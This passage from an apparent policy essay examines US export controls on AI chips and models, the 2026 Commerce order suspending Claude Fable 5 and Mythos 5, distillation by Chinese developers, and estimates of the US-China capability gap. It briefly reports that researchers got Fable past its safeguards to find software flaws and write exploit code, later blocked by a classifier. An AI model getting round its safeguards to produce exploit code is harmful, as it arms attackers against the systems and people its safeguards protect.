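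Commerce could reply that distillation makes access to a model as good as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with a lot of effort, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation has become routine while reconstructing source code is slow. But a distiller also gets less, because the result is a different model.

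Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something the export rules already cover, such as a missile part. That would justify requiring a licence for some answers, but hardly for a whole model used mostly for ordinary tasks such as writing emails and fixing programs.

### A rule that BIS never enforced

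In its last days, the Biden administration created an export classification for model weights, called 4E091. It covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold that China proposed in October 2026 for its own controls. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, though the rule exempted most transfers to firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

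The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, much as the Corson panel would have ended a control once other sources existed. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have loosened the American control by releasing a strong enough open-weight model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told his officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS did not formally remove the classification until its chip rule of November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

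The rule would probably have done little to slow China directly. Leading American laboratories already had no reason to send their best weights to a Chinese competitor, and thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. The rule might have kept some weights out of poorly guarded data centres abroad. But because it didn't restrict access to the models' outputs, Chinese developers could have continued to use those outputs to distil American models.

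### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

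Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), he relied on both a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users. Harvard Law Review finds the use of the military-intelligence rule odd, because that rule concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

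Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it later traced to a report by Amazon researchers. They had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order was denying Chinese users a capability they could already get at home. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and officials may have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to bigger ones. Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global,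 2026). He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter, as they may when a company applies for a licence.

Anthropic's relationship with the administration was already bad. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Others thought the company had invited it by describing its model as too dangerous to release broadly.

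### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. A nationality check at login would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that many firms build a model into their own software, and that software may send the model requests from foreign employees or contractors without anyone choosing to use it.

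Linwei Ding would have kept his access at a company under such an order because he was a permanent resident, while a British engineer on a work visa would have lost it. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. Their departure would be a real loss, but he made the prediction on the first day, and most of those researchers may have waited to see how long the order would last.

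*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut Europe off from American models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure AI of its own. European companies that want a model nobody can switch off can download an open-weight one, and the best of those are mostly Chinese.

### How the order ended

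Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable now passes blocked requests to an older model and notifies the user. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026)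 adds that Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

The company Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export. The withdrawal a week later may have left the court with little to decide.

### Releasing to approved customers first

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and gave access to about 20 organisations at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

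OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it made the decision two weeks after Commerce had shown its power over a competitor. The company also said this kind of approval process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

The administration wanted a staged release so that intelligence agencies would have time to find threats before hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Defenders can use the same weeks to repair flaws that the model finds. Both benefits depend on the head start, so they can justify a delay even if everyone eventually gets the model.

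### What this does about copying

The June order and the GPT-5.6 request were mainly about the government's worry that people would use a model to break into computers, not about distillation. One successful request can be enough for a break-in, while a distiller needs a great many answers, most of them harmless. The new classifier therefore doesn't stop anyone from collecting Fable's solutions to mathematics problems. It may make hacking skills harder to copy, as Zhipu's failed attempt on Fable suggests.

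Uren thinks the June order would have stopped distillation only because it stopped nearly everyone. A milder rule that admitted customers by nationality would run into the grey market he describes, where suppliers already fake identity documents. When that fails, agents travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass the checks in person. A Chinese developer could then use an account whose registered owner matches the documents.

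One answer from supporters of licensing, set out in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later, since nobody can take back an ability that has spread. This argument supports a short emergency order better than a permanent one, and it is weak if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same.

Staged release is the better answer to Uren, whose argument applies to a product with millions of anonymous customers. When only 20 organisations have access, a company can check each one properly and notice if any starts requesting reasoning in very large volumes. This protection weakens as more organisations get access, because 100 large ones may have hundreds of thousands of employees between them, and it ends when the model goes on general sale.

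When a developer holds back its best model, distillers can still use the next best one. Alibaba's campaign ran from April to early June, before Fable's release, while Anthropic was offering its most capable model, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. Anthropic still told lawmakers that such campaigns would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner. If Anthropic is right, holding back the best model reduces what rivals can copy, but they can still copy a good deal.

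### What 18 days can show

The June episode showed that the government can remove an American model from the world market within hours if the company runs the model on computers it controls. The same order would not have stopped people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. The episode also showed that a leading company could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones.

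This case provides almost no evidence about whether such an order slows a rival. Fable had been on sale for three days before the order, so no Chinese developer could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available. Anthropic later published totals for Alibaba and Moonshot, but only for May to July as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell whether copying fell while the order was in force.

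Even if a Chinese developer six months behind had depended on Fable's answers for all of its progress, the order would have set it back only 18 days, or about a tenth of the gap. American companies also lost the use of Fable for those 18 days. A fair test of whether such restrictions slow rivals would need a model that stays restricted for much longer, and some way to tell what rivals would have built with it.

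### Powers in December 2026

With the 2025 classification gone, the US has no rule specifically for model weights. General export law still applies to them, so, for example, a company would need a licence to send its weights to a firm on the Entity List.

BIS can still send another letter like the one in June, though the legal doubts remain. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the president's executive order of 2 June. The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model and agree on trusted partners. The scheme is not entirely voluntary, because Kessler, who runs export controls, mentioned his powers when explaining why companies will join.

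There appears to have been no second order against a model. But these letters are confidential, and the public learned of the first one because Anthropic announced it. A company that received a narrower letter, covering a few customers or an unreleased model, might prefer to comply quietly.

Anthropic wants Congress to replace such letters with a published legal process that applies equally to every frontier developer and lets the government block unsafe releases. A House bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill would not settle whether a foreigner who asks a model a question has received an export.

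## Whether the gap between countries has changed

If restrictions have slowed Chinese AI developers, their models should be further behind American ones than they would have been without restrictions. Nobody can observe how far behind they would have been, but several groups have estimated the actual lag. Most of their estimates for the past two years fall between four and eight months, and the lag did not clearly change after any restriction.

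### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines each model's results on dozens of tests, called benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in points between the best American model and the best Chinese one. To get a lag in months, Epoch AI works out how long ago the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model is now, treating scores within one point as equal:

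$$L(t) = t - \max\{\, s \le t : U(s) \le C(t) + 1 \,\}$$

The lag is measured by comparing the best Chinese score on a given day with the best American scores on earlier days. On 1 December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored more than a point higher when it came out on 16 April, so the lag was seven and a half months. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model.

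The gap between American and Chinese models averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and never fell below four.

Small changes in the scores can change the lag in months a lot. Epoch AI later revised the score of DeepSeek's V3.2, released that same 1 December, from 144.6 to 146.5, and that of o3 from 146.8 to 147.3. On the new scores, o3 counts as no better than V3.2, so the same rule measures the lag from the release of GPT-5. This gives a lag of about four months, nearly halving the earlier estimate.

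The gap in points is steadier, but it depends on the starting date. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington research group, uses Epoch AI's index to give approximate gaps of 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. The first figure exaggerates the later progress. In Epoch AI's table, Alibaba released a model scoring 112 on 28 September 2023, and the Chinese start-up 01.AI released one scoring 117 on 2 November. These releases cut the gap to GPT-4 to about 9 points within weeks, because Chinese companies had only just begun to release serious models.

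Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, SCSP put it at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163, a gap of 5 points. These scores predate this autumn's American releases, including Claude Fable 5.2.

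The US government does its own tests. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models when it came out in April. Like Epoch AI, the centre estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

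CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That six-month lag is two months shorter than V4 Pro's. But the two results are only two months apart and concern different companies' models, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

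### Why the measures disagree

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only two months behind. CAISI's estimate was six months longer because V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on private tests than on public ones. On three mathematics competitions with public problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On CAISI's own private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On another private set of puzzles, the scores were 46 and 79.

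CAISI belongs to the department that runs export controls, and that department has an interest in showing that China is behind. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. The results for GLM-5.2 were similar. Z.ai ranked it between two recent versions of Claude Opus for coding, but it did much worse than an older Opus version on CAISI's private test.

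The measured gap also depends on how an index weights its tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3 on two indexes in the week it came out. It was one and a half months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding jobs and tasks for AI agents. On a preliminary estimate of its Epoch AI score, it was more than five months behind. Kimi K3 was close to the best American models at coding but much weaker at advanced mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

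The smallest reported gap is measured in benchmark scores rather than time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Scores on a scale that ends at 100 bunch together near the top, so a small difference there may correspond to a larger one on harder tasks. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

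Distillation may make a model look better on benchmarks than it is. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers chooses which questions to ask, and has an incentive to ask ones like those in well-known tests. The resulting model then does well on those tests and less well on tasks the questions didn't cover. A developer can also produce this pattern without distillation, by tuning its training to public tests. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do more of this tuning, and that its index therefore probably understates the gap. A low score on a private test shows that a model is weaker than its public scores suggest, but not whether distillation or tuning is the cause.

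In a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. The testers had switched the safeguards off, so they could measure abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

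The explanation is plausible, but GLM-5.2 doesn't fit it. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distillation too, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier in hacking, a smaller gap than it had overall. Z.ai may have put more work into its model's hacking ability than Moonshot did.

All these comparisons measure how long ago American models were only as good as today's Chinese one. Another approach is to estimate how long China will take to match today's best American model, which will be longer if American developers are improving faster. In July, scaling01 forecast from fitted trend lines that a Chinese model would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Backward-looking measures also exclude models that American companies keep to themselves, although Chinese companies have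 begun to withhold some of theirs too.

### The restrictions beside the series

The table lists the main American measures alongside the nearest available gap on Epoch AI's index. The figures come from different editions of the index, so a difference of a point or two means little.

| Date | Restriction | Gap on the index |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips | No comparable scores |
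| October 2023 | Ban on the slower chips Nvidia had designed to meet the 2022 limits | About 9 points in early November |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need | About 3 points in January 2025 |
| April 2025 | Stop to sales of Nvidia's H20, which the government allowed again that summer | About 9 points in November |
| January 2026 | Loosening, as Commerce begins to consider licences for better chips | Average of 8 points from January to May |
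| February to October 2026 | Public accusations of distillation and stronger defences by American companies | About 5 points in July |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Too early to measure |

The gap in this table shrank by two thirds after the ban of October 2023, but that doesn't mean the ban helped China. A better explanation is that Chinese developers were learning to train large models and that DeepSeek quickly worked out how to build a reasoning model.

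Chip controls also take time to work, because a company keeps the chips it has already bought. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a chip that was legal to sell to China until the 2023 ban. The models that came out in early 2025 therefore mostly show what Chinese companies could do with chips they had already bought. If a control takes a year or two to affect finished models, the gap just after it takes effect doesn't reflect its impact, and the government has changed the rules again by the time that impact can be measured.

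The measures also overlapped, and their effects probably depend on each other. Distillation saves chips, so blocking it should harm a developer that is short of chips more than one with plenty. Any effect that the two measures have only in combination cannot be correctly divided between them.

The developers adapt by renting chips abroad, smuggling them, or designing models that need fewer. A small change in the gap could therefore mean that a restriction had no effect, or that it had a large effect that the developers spent a lot of money and effort offsetting. The gap also depends on when American companies release models. It widened by more than a point and a half in April 2026 because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Moonshot released Kimi K2.6.

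The largest obstacle is that no one can observe how China would have done if it could have bought any chip it wanted. Other countries are poor substitutes for that comparison. French companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, yet in Epoch AI's scores the model that the French developer Mistral released in May 2025 was more than four points behind the one Alibaba had released a week earlier. Access to chips isn't enough by itself, and AI development in a China without restrictions would not have followed the same course as in France.

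Official claims about why China has progressed are hard to verify for the same reason. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. SCSP also wants tougher measures against distillation, but it acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate copied gains from China's own work.

The November rule on rented chips may allow a better test, because it doesn't affect every developer equally. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot had been keeping up with Chinese competitors that own their chips, and falls behind them after the rule, the rule is a likely cause. The test would show the rule's effect on Moonshot rather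 than on China as a whole, since Moonshot's customers and engineers could move to a competitor.

### What chip controls have done

Chinese developers have said publicly that they lack computing power. Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was a problem for DeepSeek. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote a huge amount to next-generation research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent at most.

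DeepSeek says in its technical report on V3.2 that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computing power to train it. This is the most convincing admission, since a company has little reason to advertise a weakness in a product it has just released.

Zilan Qian, who also studied the transfer stations, reaches the same conclusion as an outside observer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian calls advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on Chinese computing power. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes inefficient chips cheaper to run but doesn't make up for the shortage of advanced ones. Qian adds that the shortage makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers because they have less freedom to try new ideas there.

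The shortage is severe, so the odd thing is how little it shows in the models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and the lag at about six and a half months. On the trend in which methods become about three times as efficient each year, a country with a sixteenth of the computing would need about two and a half years to match a given model:

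$$\frac{\ln 16}{\ln 3} \approx 2.5$$

This exaggerates the expected lag, because no American company trains one model on all of the country's chips. Comparing two models avoids that problem. By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, almost seven times as many. Eight and a half months of ordinary progress would account for a factor of about 2.2. DeepSeek's own ingenuity, answers copied from other models, and errors in the estimates could explain the remaining factor of three. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the remaining factor could easily be smaller.

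Efficiency is the main evidence against chip controls. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence says Chinese researchers have become good at adapting their models to domestic chips, and thinks DeepSeek's gains raise doubts about the usefulness of the controls. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. But a shortage of Nvidia chips gives developers a reason to make their models more efficient and to switch to domestic chips, so both changes are partly signs that the controls are having an effect. They would show that the controls had failed only if Chinese developers ended up with as much useful computing as they would have had without the controls. Liang's complaint to investors about the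 supply of Huawei chips suggests that they have far less than that.

The controls also don't explain the whole difference in computing. 80,000 Hours notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Companies with so much less income would own fewer chips even without the controls, although Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI with money from their other businesses.

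Benchmarks also don't measure much of the effect of chip controls, because they test how well one copy of a model does on a fixed set of tasks. The number of chips determines how many copies a company can run, how quickly they answer, and how many experiments its researchers can try. A country with equally good models but far fewer chips could provide those models to fewer workers, soldiers and scientists. Chip controls may already have held China back a good deal in this way while making little difference to its benchmark scores.

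The first detailed reports of delays came this November, from unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times. They said Z.ai had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month, partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation, and that the rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more between models if it loses all its foreign computing.

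If Moonshot's next model improves on the last by the usual amount but takes twice as long, the company would progress at half its usual rate. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot has been gaining about 14 index points a year, so after a year it would be 7 points lower than otherwise, or roughly six months further behind OpenAI. This is the worst case, since Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe and a longer wait may allow a larger improvement. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of GLM-5.4, and very large models are often late for technical reasons. Ahmed reports a milder forecast for China as a whole, in which the lag grows to as much as nine months.

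### What the Cold War shows

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures what East Germany gained from industrial espionage. It uses a database in which the country's foreign intelligence service recorded the items its informants sent from the West, and which researchers could read after reunification. The study matches items from 1970 to 1989 to the industries they were useful to, then examines whether industries that received more information caught up faster with the same industries in West Germany. It compares their total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

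East German industries that received more information from spying caught up faster. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East Germany's productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Earlier versions of the paper gave somewhat smaller estimates. One found that the gap would have been 9.5 percent larger, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

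The published estimate averages about 0.7 percent a year over 20 years. ITIF (2020) writes that West Germany was still 3.6 times as productive as East Germany at the end of that period. The estimate implies that West Germany would have been about 4.2 times as productive without the espionage, so 20 years of stealing brought East Germany a real gain but left most of the gap in place.

According to ITIF, East Germany spent €11 million on spying and gained €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to one. Yet the spying explains only a small part of the country's economic performance, and distillation could likewise explain only a small part of China's progress in AI.

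Two of the study's other findings seem to apply to AI. A few high-quality items produced most of the gain, which supports guarding a small number of secrets well. The gain was also larger in industries that were already close to West Germany's level. Chinese AI developers are much closer to the frontier than most East German factories were, so a stolen training recipe might help them more than the average result suggests.

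Glitz and Meyersson also found signs that espionage displaced some of East Germany's own research. A ministry that can get a Western design for almost nothing has less reason to pay scientists to invent one. If the same happens in AI, restrictions could make a rival stronger in the long run by forcing it to do its own research, as the Fudan essay predicts. But DeepSeek and Moonshot face far more competition than an East German state factory did, and the companies accused of distillation have also published original methods.

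The size of the estimate doesn't apply to AI research. East Germany had few legal ways to get advanced technology, so spying was worth more to it than it is to a country whose engineers can download papers and open-weight models. Its factories could also use a stolen process for many years, while a training method can become obsolete in months. And the study measures what East Germany gained from espionage, but not how much of that gain better security would have prevented. If West Germany had caught half the informants, the rest might still have delivered the few items that mattered.

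Research on the Western embargo is less precise. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. A National Academies panel estimated in 1987 that American export controls had cost the US economy about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Nobody has produced an equally clear estimate of how much the embargo slowed the Soviet Union, because Soviet industry had many other problems that also contributed to its lag.

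In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers despite an embargo. Its first copies appeared in the early 1970s, about eight years after IBM announced the originals. The decision also committed Soviet engineers to following designs that IBM was already replacing.

East Germany spent heavily on making its own memory chips, using stolen designs and equipment bought in breach of the embargo. In September 1988 it presented its first one-megabit chips to its leader, Erich Honecker. Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany never managed to. Its engineers knew how the chip worked, but they lacked the machines and experience to make it reliably and in large numbers.

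East Germany's experience is a stronger argument for controls on chips and chipmaking machines than for controls on AI methods. A chip factory depends on hundreds of specialised tools and on suppliers that a government can identify, whereas a method for training a model can be described in an email. However, China has far more money, engineers and customers than East Germany had, so it could eventually succeed at making chips where East Germany failed.

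### How much one restriction could change the gap

A simple calculation gives a sense of what to expect. Suppose the best Chinese models improve as fast as the best American ones, so that they stay seven months behind. One route, such as distillation, supplies a share *s* of China's yearly progress, and a restriction removes a fraction *c* of what that route supplies. After *T* months the gap has widened by

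$$\Delta L = s \times c \times T$$

If the route supplies 20 percent of progress and the restriction halves that contribution, China's progress slows by a tenth. After a year, the gap has widened by 1.2 months, to 8.2 months. The table shows the one-year increase under other assumptions.

| Share of progress from the route | Cut by half | Cut by half, but developers make up half the loss | Cut by 90 percent |
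|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 0.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 20% | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 40% | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 4.3 months |

Nobody knows which row of the table fits distillation, and the shares are only examples. The formula also leaves out two opposing effects. If copied gains build on each other, as Remler and Hayum of CNAS believe, the loss grows each year and the table's figures are too low. But a developer that falls further behind has more published methods and open products to learn from, which makes catching up easier. In that case the gap would widen for a while and then level off.

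A gap that is 1.2 months wider could matter to a government that wants time to repair flaws before a rival can exploit them, but it would be almost impossible to see in the data. It equals about 1.5 index points, and the 90 percent confidence interval for Epoch AI's average gap in early 2026 ran from 7 to 11 points. Even if the restriction kept working, it would take about three years to widen the gap by 3.5 months, and the revision of Epoch AI's scores changed the lag for a single day in December 2025 by that much.
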